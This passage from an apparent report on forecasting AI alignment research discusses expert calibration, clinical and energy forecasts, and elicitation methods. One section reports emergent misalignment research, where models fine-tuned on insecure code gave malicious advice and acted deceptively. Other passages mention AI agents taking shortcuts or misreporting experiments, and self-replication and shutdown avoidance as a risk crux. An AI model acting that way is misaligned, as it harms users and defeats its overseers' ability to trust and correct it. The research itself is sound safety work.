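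The gap between 2.8% and 0.6% comes from the choice of summary. A low median means that the risk is low in most of the simulated worlds, which may be useful to know, but the probability of the catastrophe is the mean. A person who bet at odds based on the median would lose money on average, even if the simulation were accurate. The geometric mean has the same drawback here. It can be a reasonable way to pool experts' odds, but the runs of a simulation are possible states of the world, and the probability of an event across possible states is the weighted average of its probabilities in each state.

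Resampling also leaves out any route that skips a premise, just as a simulated pipeline leaves out the route that RLHF took. To include such routes, an analyst has to add them to the model as separate paths with their own probabilities, because widening the distributions on the existing gates does not account for them.

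## How well experts have predicted research outcomes

A pipeline model built on expert judgement is only useful if the experts can tell which research will succeed. Nobody seems to have scored forecasts of whether alignment agendas will pass gates, but several teams have scored forecasts of machine learning experiments, clinical trials and energy technologies. Their studies test three skills: ranking ideas from more to less promising, stating calibrated probabilities, and judging events many years and several steps away.

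An expert can rank agendas well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose ten agendas reach the second gate and four pass. An expert who gave 90% to each of those four and 80% to each of the other six ranked them perfectly, but the average forecast was 84% and the pass rate was 40%. Another expert who gave all ten 40% was well calibrated, but a funder could not use those forecasts to choose between agendas. A pipeline model requires calibrated forecasts because it multiplies the probabilities.

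### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested only ranking. They asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which idea in each of 45 pairs had worked better. Both ideas in a pair came from the results of the same published paper, and the winner was the one that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it.

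The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as random guessing. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues used the answers to identify the best researchers, which a funder could not do in advance. They also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on past results and connected it to a paper search. This system was right for 64.4% of the pairs.

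The researchers agreed with one another slightly more than their accuracy justified. On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time. Five people answering by coin toss would match the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own answer counts toward it. A panel's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it knows the answer.

The test was small. The model beat the majority vote by seven pairs, and the 95% intervals for the two success rates (roughly 50% to 77% and 35% to 63%) overlap. Each topic had between six and twelve pairs, so there are too few alignment pairs to judge on their own. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs in this test as a challenging subset. The model got 77% on the full set of 1,585, so the researchers might have done better on ordinary pairs too. A funder would also spend much longer on an agenda than nine minutes with a summary.

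The model's improvement is perhaps the most useful result for alignment. GPT-4.1 was initially right only 51.9% of the time on the full set, even with the paper search, but training it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners raised that to 77%. Its original training data presumably included a great deal of machine learning research, so exposure to papers seems to have helped much less than practice on cases with known outcomes. Alignment researchers have also read their field's papers, but they have seen few agendas reach the later gates.

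The trained model kept some of its advantage on new ideas. In 33 comparisons of unpublished ideas, which each took researchers about 103 hours to carry out, it correctly predicted which idea would do better 63.6% of the time. If a funder had 50 pairs of agendas and one agenda in each pair was going to pass the next gate, choosing with that accuracy would find about 32 of the 50, compared with 25 by chance. That improvement would be useful, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

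### Predicting how much an idea will help

Two studies from 2026 asked newer models for numerical predictions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to working machine learning programs, made the changes, and asked five models to predict each new score. The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. The actual outcomes explained 49% of the variation in its predictions, compared with 13% for the weakest model, Kimi K3.

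Predicting whether a change would improve or worsen the score was easier here than it would be for real proposals, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half the changes to be designed to worsen it. The changes still had to be plausible, and many had the opposite of their intended effect, but forecasters could gain some accuracy by guessing the intention. That would not help with alignment proposals, because researchers intend all of them to work.

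Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated the size of the changes. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, because the largest changes are partly luck. Someone deciding whether to run an experiment has only the forecast, so it is more useful to know how large the change turns out to be for a given prediction. The published figures imply that the actual change averaged about 80% of what Opus 5.5 predicted (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61) and between 62% and 72% of what the other models predicted, so by this measure the forecasts overestimated the changes.

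Performance also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained between 39% and 94% of the variation, and those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explained between 2% and 81%. A forecaster's accuracy on one kind of experiment may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, which is a reason to be careful about using calibration questions from a neighbouring subject.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the exact scores of 1,173 experiments from four AI research tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores. The simplest baseline, predicting that each score would equal the previous one, had an average error of 0.61 on the paper's scale. Some error is unavoidable because the same experiment gives somewhat different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this unavoidable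 error was at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

Neither study compares these forecasts with human ones. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to choose experiments and interpret the results, but did not score their predictions. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach a given score. Choosing experiments is a skill related to forecasting, but a researcher who chooses them one at a time can recover from a bad guess, which a funder who commits to an agenda for two years mostly can't do.

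Both studies also test forecasts over hours or days, on tasks with a numerical score. They are good evidence that models can help rank ideas at the first gate. Neither study collected probabilities, so they don't show whether a model's 30% estimate for an agenda is reliable.

### Expectations of an AI researcher

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* surveyed twelve coauthors, who gave probabilities for how well an AI agent would do with six days, $3,000 of model use and a research question from an unpublished paper. The team ran the test on two questions, and the original papers' authors graded the results.

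| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The paper deserves at least a "weak accept" | Median 30% | No, both graders rejected the papers |
| The agent makes minor findings that interest the original authors | Median 60% | Yes |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
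| The paper has obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, both exceeded the page limit |
| The agent misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 expected it | Not in the final papers |

The group was right about most of these outcomes, including the two for which it gave probabilities. Its clearest mistake was underestimating the agents' engineering ability. The agents fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, but they gave up on promising ideas after weak tests and responded to criticism by adding caveats.

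The survey can't establish whether the group was calibrated, because two papers by the same model are close to a single observation and a forecast of 30% is compatible with either result. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and one of them had answered the survey. But the mistake about engineering matters for a pipeline, since experts who underestimate what AI agents can build will probably also underestimate how many agendas pass the first gate, where most of the work is running experiments.

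### A result that surprised the field

Alignment researchers have also taken part in at least one test of whether they could predict a particular finding. In early 2025, a team that included Owain Evans of Truthful AI trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and sometimes praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team named this effect emergent misalignment.

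Before announcing that training a model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones included among plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reported, in posts quoted in thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. He later told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version published in *Nature*, also reports that nobody had predicted it, as far as the team knew.

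The design was good because it kept hindsight from influencing the answers. Many people responded to the announcement by saying the result was obvious, which would have been hard to dispute without the survey. But Evans called it "a little survey" and did not give scores or the number of participants.

This kind of survey is also a poor guide to how often researchers are surprised, because a team is much more likely to run one when it already has a strange result. In a fairer test, outsiders would predict the result of every experiment that a group of teams ran over several months, including the dull ones.

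Even so, a single surprise of this kind can make a forecast about a gate wrong. An expert estimating whether a training method will work at frontier scale considers the known ways it could fail. Before 2025, those would not have included the possibility that training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour well beyond that task. Evans gives a later example from Anthropic, which uses versions of its models without safeguards to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic meant these versions only to be willing to help with anything, but some turned out to be somewhat misaligned, and Anthropic had not noticed.

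### Investigators forecasting their own trials

The best evidence on calibration comes from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials how likely their trial was to get a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, to recruit as many patients as planned, and to finish on time. The 740 who replied were in much the same position as an alignment researcher estimating the prospects of their own agenda.

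Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts using the Brier score and the area under the curve (AUC). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The AUC measures only how well the forecasts rank the outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

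| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events. Their forecasts of the scientific result were no more accurate overall than always saying 50%, although they could tell better prospects from worse ones reasonably well. Their optimism fits Colson and Cooke's finding that most experts fail a test of calibration.

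The average forecast of a significant result was 1.38 times the actual rate, and an error of that size compounds across the stages of a pipeline. If alignment researchers overstated all four transition probabilities in the running example by that factor, they would estimate the path probability at 13% instead of 3.6%. A funder who wanted a 90% chance of at least one success would then back 17 agendas instead of 63, and the actual chance would be only 46%.

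An analyst in medicine who knows that forecasts averaged 60% when the success rate was 43% could lower new forecasts to correct for the overestimate, without changing their order. An alignment analyst doesn't know the success rate, so they could only borrow the size of the correction from another field, which has the same problems as borrowing a base rate.

The timing forecasts are the most worrying for alignment because a gate has to include a deadline. An expert who says that 40 of 100 agendas will pass the second gate within two years is predicting both whether the methods work and how quickly the teams can show it. The investigators could hardly tell which of their trials would finish on time, and they were far too optimistic about nearly all of them. They would have done much better by giving every trial a 27% chance, which is the share that finished on time in a large set of similar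 trials. That forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.14.

An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking separately how many of the 100 methods would eventually work at scale and how many of those would do so within two years. The analyst could then compare the second answer with how long earlier agendas took, which is easier to find out than whether they succeeded.

Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, and nobody paid them to be accurate. The results for the scientific outcome come from the 104 trials that reported first, which were larger and more often late-stage than typical trials. Benjamin and colleagues did not ask outsiders to forecast the same trials, so it is unclear how much of the optimism came from investigators judging their own work. Bansal and colleagues checked for this in AI models and found that the models' forecasts were no more optimistic for their own ideas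 than for other models' ideas.

### Forecasts decades ahead

No one has had time to score long-range forecasts of alignment research, but energy researchers have been forecasting progress in their own field for years. For *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith interviewed 18 specialists in 2007 about solar modules, which then cost around $3.50 per watt of capacity in bulk. They first asked whether any kind of module would fall to $0.30 per watt by 2030, roughly the price at which solar power could compete with other large low-carbon sources. The first respondents called this price "way too low", so Curtright and colleagues added a target of $1.20.

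All 18 experts gave at least a 70% chance that solar module prices would fall to $1.20 a watt by 2030, and most were certain of it. Only 7 thought prices were more likely than not to reach $0.30 a watt by then, and only 10 thought so for 2050. Modules were selling on the world market for less than $0.30 a watt by the early 2020s, well before 2030.

The experts all forecast the same event, so there is only one outcome to score, which is too little to prove that they were badly calibrated. An expert who gave it 40% made a reasonable forecast. But the experts also misjudged how it would happen. Curtright and colleagues thought that getting below $1 would probably require a new class of device. Manufacturers did it with crystalline silicon, the established technology. Even the most optimistic of the six experts who assessed crystalline silicon in detail gave a best estimate of $0.60 for 2030.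 They seem not to have foreseen how much manufacturers would improve the technology by producing so much of it.

Based on these forecasts, Curtright and colleagues concluded that solar power might struggle to compete for the next 40 years, and advised governments to be cautious about large subsidies for existing panels. The same experts had said that wider deployment would cut prices more than research would, which turned out to be an important clue.

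The solar forecasts were part of a wider pattern. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts from experts and from two simple formulas against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. One formula assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and the other that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and the formulas' central estimates were closer.

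Even so, all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. The six technologies are therefore not independent tests. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, notes that the comparison covers at most ten years, so it is a weaker test of long-range judgement than the solar forecasts for 2030.

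An alignment analyst cannot use the formulas instead, because they require a long series of costs for the same product, and alignment has no equivalent measure. Most existing measures are benchmark scores, and researchers replace the benchmarks when they become too easy for the models.

Wind experts were also too pessimistic. The cost of wind power fell faster than a large group of them had forecast in 2015. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a second survey five years later, in which experts expected much lower costs than before, partly because of the reductions they had just seen. They also gave wide ranges. According to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, they saw a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 54% to 64% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. Their high-cost case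 allowed for much slower progress or even a near-term rise in costs.

The experts were sensible to change their minds, but this means that a long-range forecast depends heavily on when the interview takes place. A panel of alignment researchers would probably give different answers just after a breakthrough than just after a scandal, even about gates ten years away. An analyst can test for this by repeating the interviews a few months later.

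Experts may do better if the analyst asks them to rate the factors that inform a forecast instead of making the forecast themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customised. The analyst then uses historical data to convert these ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges easily overlap actual costs, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but it is sensible to have experts judge the technology and to derive the forecast from historical data.

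An alignment version could include questions that experts could probably answer well, such as how many parts of a model a method has to change, or whether it has to be redesigned for each new model. But nobody has the historical data needed to convert those answers into a probability of passing a gate.

### Optimism about projects, pessimism about fields

Trial investigators expected too much success and energy experts expected too little progress, so an analyst can't assume that experts always err in the same direction. This may be because the two groups answered different kinds of question. The investigators judged whether a particular project would meet its target, while the solar experts judged whether anyone, using any technology, would reach a certain price, which could happen through routes and investments that no expert had in mind.

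A pipeline model of alignment research uses answers to the first kind of question (the transition probabilities) to answer the second (whether at least one agenda succeeds). If the pattern holds in alignment, the transition probabilities will be too high for the agendas experts know, and the model will leave out successes from agendas nobody has thought of yet. These errors partly cancel in the total, but an analyst has no reason to expect them to be equal.

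The explanation is tentative because the two groups differ in other ways. The investigators had a personal stake in their trials and were forecasting a few years ahead. Energy prices fell during an unusual boom. The experts might have looked too hopeful if they had forecast other technologies, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic passenger aircraft.

### Whether alignment gates are easier to predict

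Alignment gates may be easier to forecast than the events in these studies. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study had to choose between two methods that were both good enough to appear in the same paper, so the difference in performance may often have been small. A gate with a clear threshold, such as halving a type of misbehaviour, separates strong methods from weak ones more sharply. The models in Bansal and colleagues' study also predicted the direction of change more accurately when small changes were excluded.

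An expert judging a later gate also has more evidence. An agenda that reaches adversarial testing has a record at two earlier gates, whereas most of these studies asked about untried ideas. And if almost every method fails at a particular gate, an expert who knows only that can be fairly accurate. The clinical investigators would have avoided most of their error about timing by assuming that their trial would be late like the others.

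There is stronger reason to expect worse forecasts at the later gates, because whether a method has survived adversarial testing depends on who the testers were and how hard they tried, whereas a clinical trial has a fixed endpoint and a solar module has a price. *TasteVal* offers some evidence that a clear measure matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell to about half its usual level or less. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the tasks involved choosing experiments rather than forecasting their results.

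Experts also get little practice predicting outcomes at the later gates, and practice helped Wen and colleagues' model more than anything else did. The discovery of emergent misalignment shows that experts are still learning basic facts about how training affects models. The later gates also depend on future models, so forecasts about them have the same weakness as the solar forecasts, which judged a technology by its state at the time.

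The evidence therefore supports different uses of expert judgement at different gates. At the first gate, experts and models can probably rank agendas somewhat better than chance, and an analyst can check their probabilities within months. At the second, the clinical results suggest keeping an expert's ranking but treating the probabilities as too high, especially when the expert works on the agenda or the deadline is short. At the third and fourth, no study is similar enough to show even whether expert probabilities are likely to be too high or too low. An analyst who uses them there should give them wide distributions, and not narrow these just because the experts agree.

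## Measuring how much of an estimate is information

An estimate contains information about an agenda only if different facts about that agenda would have led to a different estimate. Suppose an expert gives a 0.4 chance that a method will pass the second gate (success on a frontier-scale model). If the expert would have said 0.4 even about a method whose effect shrinks as models grow, the number comes from temperament, the wording of the question or a habit of giving middling answers, and could be close to the true rate only by luck.

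Forecasting records from other fields give a rough idea of how far to trust experts in general. An analyst can also use several tests to check a particular set of estimates for alignment agendas before the outcomes are known. These tests can show that an estimate is based on little information, but they can't prove that it is right.

### Claimed and actual experience

The simplest test is to compare an expert's pseudo-count with the number of real agendas the expert has seen. Suppose an expert's quartiles for the third gate (independent adversarial testing) imply a pseudo-count of 29, but the expert has closely followed only three agendas that reached that gate. A uniform prior adds two imaginary cases, for a total of five. The other 24 must come from another source, perhaps a theory of why defences break or long experience in computer security. The narrow distribution may be justified if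 the expert can name that source. Otherwise, the expert should widen it.

The analyst can also ask how far new results would move the estimate. If the mean is *m* and the pseudo-count is *s*, then after *k* failures in a row the mean should fall to

*m* × *s* / (*s* + *k*)

Three failures should lower an estimate of 0.3 to 0.27 if the pseudo-count is 29, but to 0.19 if it is 5. An expert whose quartiles imply a pseudo-count of 29 but who expects three failures to lower the estimate to 0.19 has given contradictory answers and needs to choose between them.

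When an analyst updates a prior on *n* results, the results get a weight of *n*/(*n* + *s*) in the new estimate and the prior gets the rest. Among the eight agendas in the earlier table, two had clear results at the second gate, so a uniform prior (*s* = 2) still has half the weight in the resulting estimate of 0.75. At the fourth gate, where there were no clear results, the prior has all the weight. These weights don't measure the quality of the data. The eight passes at the first gate get a weight of 80%, even though they come from a list that leaves out most of the failures.

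### Which agenda, or which expert?

If experts know something about individual agendas, their estimates should differ between agendas in ways they agree on. In this invented table, three experts estimate the percentage chance that each of four agendas will pass the second gate:

| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C | Agenda D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
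| Second expert | 30 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Third expert | 50 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

To split the variance, the analyst squares each estimate's distance from the overall average of 40 and adds up the squares, which gives 2,400. The experts' averages differ from 40 by −15, 0 and 15, and each covers four estimates, so differences between experts account for 4 × (225 + 0 + 225) = 1,800, or 75% of the total. The agendas' averages differ from 40 by −5, −5, 0 and 10, and each covers three estimates, so differences between agendas account for 3 × (25 + 25 + 0 + 100) = 450, or 19%. The remaining 6% is variation in individual estimates that neither set of averages accounts for.

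Knowing which expert gave an estimate helps predict it much more than knowing which agenda it was about. This is a problem for a pipeline model, which multiplies the estimates themselves. The rankings are more consistent, since all three experts put agenda D first. Once each expert's average is subtracted, differences between agendas account for three quarters of the remaining variation. Chance alone would produce differences that large only about 3% of the time. A funder could reasonably use this panel to choose D over A, but not to decide how many agendas to back. Even the agreement about D is weak evidence if all three experts read the same favorable paper.

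Splitting the variance differently tests whether the experts' ranges are wide enough to account for their disagreement. The variance of a linear pool equals the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. If the three experts' means are 25%, 40% and 55%, disagreement between them makes up 29% of the pooled variance when each has a pseudo-count of five, and 67% when each has a pseudo-count of 29. The highest and lowest means are 30 points apart, so at least one expert is wrong by 15 points or more, whatever the true rate is. With a pseudo-count of 29, that error is nearly twice the standard deviation they claim.

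In real panels, disagreement between experts often makes up most of the variance. *Too early to pick winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2014) brought together elicitations by teams at Harvard, UMass Amherst and the Italian institute FEEM, in which 114 experts judged how public research funding would change the costs of five energy technologies by 2030. In the Harvard and FEEM studies, disagreement made up more than half of the variance in 21 of 27 cases, each covering one technology at one level of funding. For solar power with high funding, it made up 17% among FEEM's mainly European experts and about 80% among Harvard's American ones. Anadon and colleagues suggest that individual experts may be overconfident, or that some of them know things the others don't.

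### Changing what should not matter

An analyst can also change something irrelevant to the agenda and see whether the estimate moves, such as by asking a random half of the panel how many of 100 agendas will fail and the other half how many will pass. The EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* reports that in one large survey of AI researchers, seemingly similar questions about an AI catastrophe produced average answers from 9% to 19.4%. In a pipeline, the analyst should rerun the model with one gate split in two and with a different prior, since sharing one uniform prior between the gates raised the path probability from 6.25% to 20%.

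The interview setting also affects how wide a range experts give. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) covers 19 elicitations involving 215 experts on the 2030 costs of the same five technologies. Its analysis excludes three of the studies because they did not specify their policy assumptions. In the remaining 16, experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered by post or online, after adjusting for the technology, the expert's background and the level of research funding. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry, and European experts gave ranges about 12% narrower than American ones.

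A 33% difference in width changes the number of imaginary agendas considerably. The width of a beta distribution is roughly proportional to 1/√(*s* + 1), so an expert whose online answers imply a pseudo-count of nine would give answers in person that imply one between four and five. Most of the extra width came from the optimistic end, since experts interviewed in person thought the best case could be cheaper. Nemet and colleagues suspect that a good interviewer gets people to think harder about extremes. But nobody assigned the experts to interviews at random, and people who agree to meet an interviewer may already think more broadly. All the factors together explained only about 23% of the variation in the ranges.

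Group discussion can have a similar effect. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, collected experts' estimates before and after a workshop. Afterwards, the experts agreed with one another more and gave wider ranges.

These shifts are hard to interpret without a comparison, so the analyst should also change a fact that ought to affect the estimate. In Nemet and colleagues' data, experts who imagined larger research budgets expected lower costs, which suggests they were responding to the question. For an alignment agenda, the analyst could ask, "What would your estimate be if the method's effect had halved each time the model grew tenfold?" If that changes the estimate by two points and rewording the question changes it by ten, the estimate depends more on the wording than on the research finding.

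Experts can base their estimates only on the facts they have. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes a pilot in which the forecasting site Metaculus and the Federation of American Scientists had forecasters judge research proposals. The forecasters found it hard to judge the chance of success because the proposals lacked details of the methods and of any preliminary work. An analyst who sends experts a one-page summary of an agenda should expect their estimates to reflect mainly their general view of the field.

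### Whether experts revise when they said they would

A more demanding test is to have experts commit in advance to what would change their minds. Suppose an expert gives 0.4 for the second gate, and another team will publish a relevant experiment next month. The expert gives the experiment a 60% chance of working, and would move to 0.5 if it works and 0.25 if it fails. These answers are consistent, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. If the experiment then fails and the expert stays at 0.4, the analyst should ask why. The expert may have found a flaw in the experiment. But if this happens repeatedly, the estimate probably never depended on such experiments.

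The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this with AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

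The two groups' views barely converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk, rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

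The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Most would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

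Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% (sceptics) and 40% (worried group) for a set of very bad outcomes from AI.

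An earlier, larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. That is plausible, but people who have already heard the main arguments also have no reason to change their forecasts when they hear them again. Academics who test their theories together seem somewhat more flexible. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no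 change and 41% found it too complicated for a simple answer.

A forecast for 2100 is an extreme case, and estimates of transition probabilities should do better on this test because some relevant experiments finish within months. The FRI findings still suggest asking alignment researchers about future results rather than about the arguments for and against an agenda. They also suggest treating colleagues' opinions with care, because one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers changed their minds. If every expert on a panel is waiting for the others to change their minds, their estimates contain less information than the size of the panel implies.

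### How many outcomes it takes

Once agendas start to pass or fail, an analyst can directly measure how much information an estimate contains. Suppose an expert gives each agenda a 30% chance of passing a gate, while a simple baseline gives each a 15% chance. Each pass doubles the odds that the expert's figure is right rather than the baseline's, because a pass is twice as likely under the expert's figure (0.30/0.15). Each failure multiplies those odds by 0.82 (0.70/0.85).

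To find the average gain per case, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of each factor. If the true rate is 30%, the average is

0.3 × ln(0.30/0.15) + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.85) = 0.072

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Odds of ten to one require ln(10), or 2.303 nats. At 0.072 nats per case, the analyst needs about 2.303/0.072 = 32 cases.

An expert who is exactly right would need about 32 finished agendas to build a fairly convincing lead, with odds of ten to one, over a baseline that is wrong by a factor of two. Even with 32 cases, the chance of reaching those odds is only about 50%. If seven agendas pass instead of the expected nine or ten, the odds end up almost exactly even, and there is a 21% chance that seven or fewer pass. For an 80% chance of reaching ten to one, the analyst would need a little over 70 cases, which is about as many agendas as the whole field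 has.

The number of cases depends heavily on how far apart the two forecasts are:

| Baseline forecast, when the true rate is 30% | Average information per case | Cases for odds of ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.324 nats | 8 |
| 15% | 0.072 nats | 32 |
| 25% | 0.0064 nats | 360 |

A few outcomes can show that an estimate is absurd, but alignment research will not produce enough of them in any reasonable time to distinguish 25% from 30%, so a difference that small is hardly worth arguing about.

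An expert who can tell which agendas are more likely to pass needs fewer cases. Suppose half of the agendas have a 50% chance of passing and half have a 10% chance, and the expert knows which are which. Compared with a baseline that gives every agenda the correct average of 30%, the expert gains about 0.10 nats per case and needs 23 cases. Because the baseline already has the right average, the whole gain comes from information about individual agendas.

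These calculations assume that outcomes are independent. Agendas that fail because of the same new model are not independent, and neither are related calibration questions, so each group counts as fewer cases than it contains.

### The dispute over false precision

Researchers who accept that an estimate contains little information still disagree about how to report it. Many Bayesians would state a full probability distribution anyway. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* argues that judgement is unavoidable in science, so people should exercise it as carefully and objectively as they can. On this view, a funder who refuses to assign a probability to the third gate still relies on one when deciding whether to pay for an agenda. Writing the prior down at least lets others criticise and update it.

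Granger Morgan, a coauthor of the 2008 solar study, has used elicitation for decades but warns against overusing it. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he points out that some topics have no experts whose knowledge supports a prediction. That warning applies especially to the later gates, which depend on models that do not exist yet. Morgan also argues that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to research. It should come after the best available research, and only if that research still leaves too little to support a timely decision. But he also considers words such as "unlikely" inadequate without numbers.

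Other researchers would replace the single probability with a range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. An estimate from the visible sides alone would be 1/3, which does not show that half the die is unknown.

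To apply Lohn's method to a gate, an expert gives three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence that the agenda will pass, the strength of the evidence that it will fail, and ignorance. Answers of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 give a probability of 0.3, and so do answers of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.9. The belief and the plausibility are both 0.3 in the first case, but 0.03 and 0.93 in the second. Lohn notes that the sceptics and the worried group in the adversarial collaboration could in principle have had the same belief in a catastrophe, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. They might have differed only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they did not know.

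Lohn admits that the method has its own difficulties. Experts have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities, and different rules for combining their judgments can give very different results. In one example, two experts assign 15% and 20% certainty to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule combines these into 4.2%, and another gives a range of 3% to 32%.

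An expert can give just a limit instead of a full range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows experts to give bounds on a probability when they cannot give a single value or a distribution. Suppose a panel will say only that the four transition probabilities are at most 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The path probability is then at most 16.8%, and a 90% chance of one success requires at least 13 agendas. A funder with money for only five therefore can't expect to be 90% sure of a success.

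An analyst can report uncertainty as honestly with a distribution as with a range. The simulated path probability has a 90% range of 0.2% to 11.6%, and readers who see that range are unlikely to think the analyst measured the probability precisely. The risk is that people will quote only the average. But the range can also give false precision, because its width comes from an assumed pseudo-count of five at every gate.

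### When better information would change a decision

A funder does not need a precise estimate if every reasonable estimate leads to the same choice. In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning something before making a choice improves the outcome, on average. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term for how much an answer is expected to change someone's belief. The two can differ a lot, because a belief can change without affecting any decision.

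Suppose, using invented figures, that a small experiment costs $200,000 and a frontier-scale trial costs $5 million. A funder can start the trial straight away or run the small experiment first and cancel the trial if it fails. If the experiment has a probability *p* of success, running it first saves an average of $5 million × (1 − *p*) in trial costs, which is more than the experiment costs whenever *p* is below 0.96. This assumes that a method that fails the small experiment would also fail at scale, and that the delay does little harm. An expert who estimates *p* at 0.3 and one who estimates it at 0.9 should therefore both run the small experiment first.

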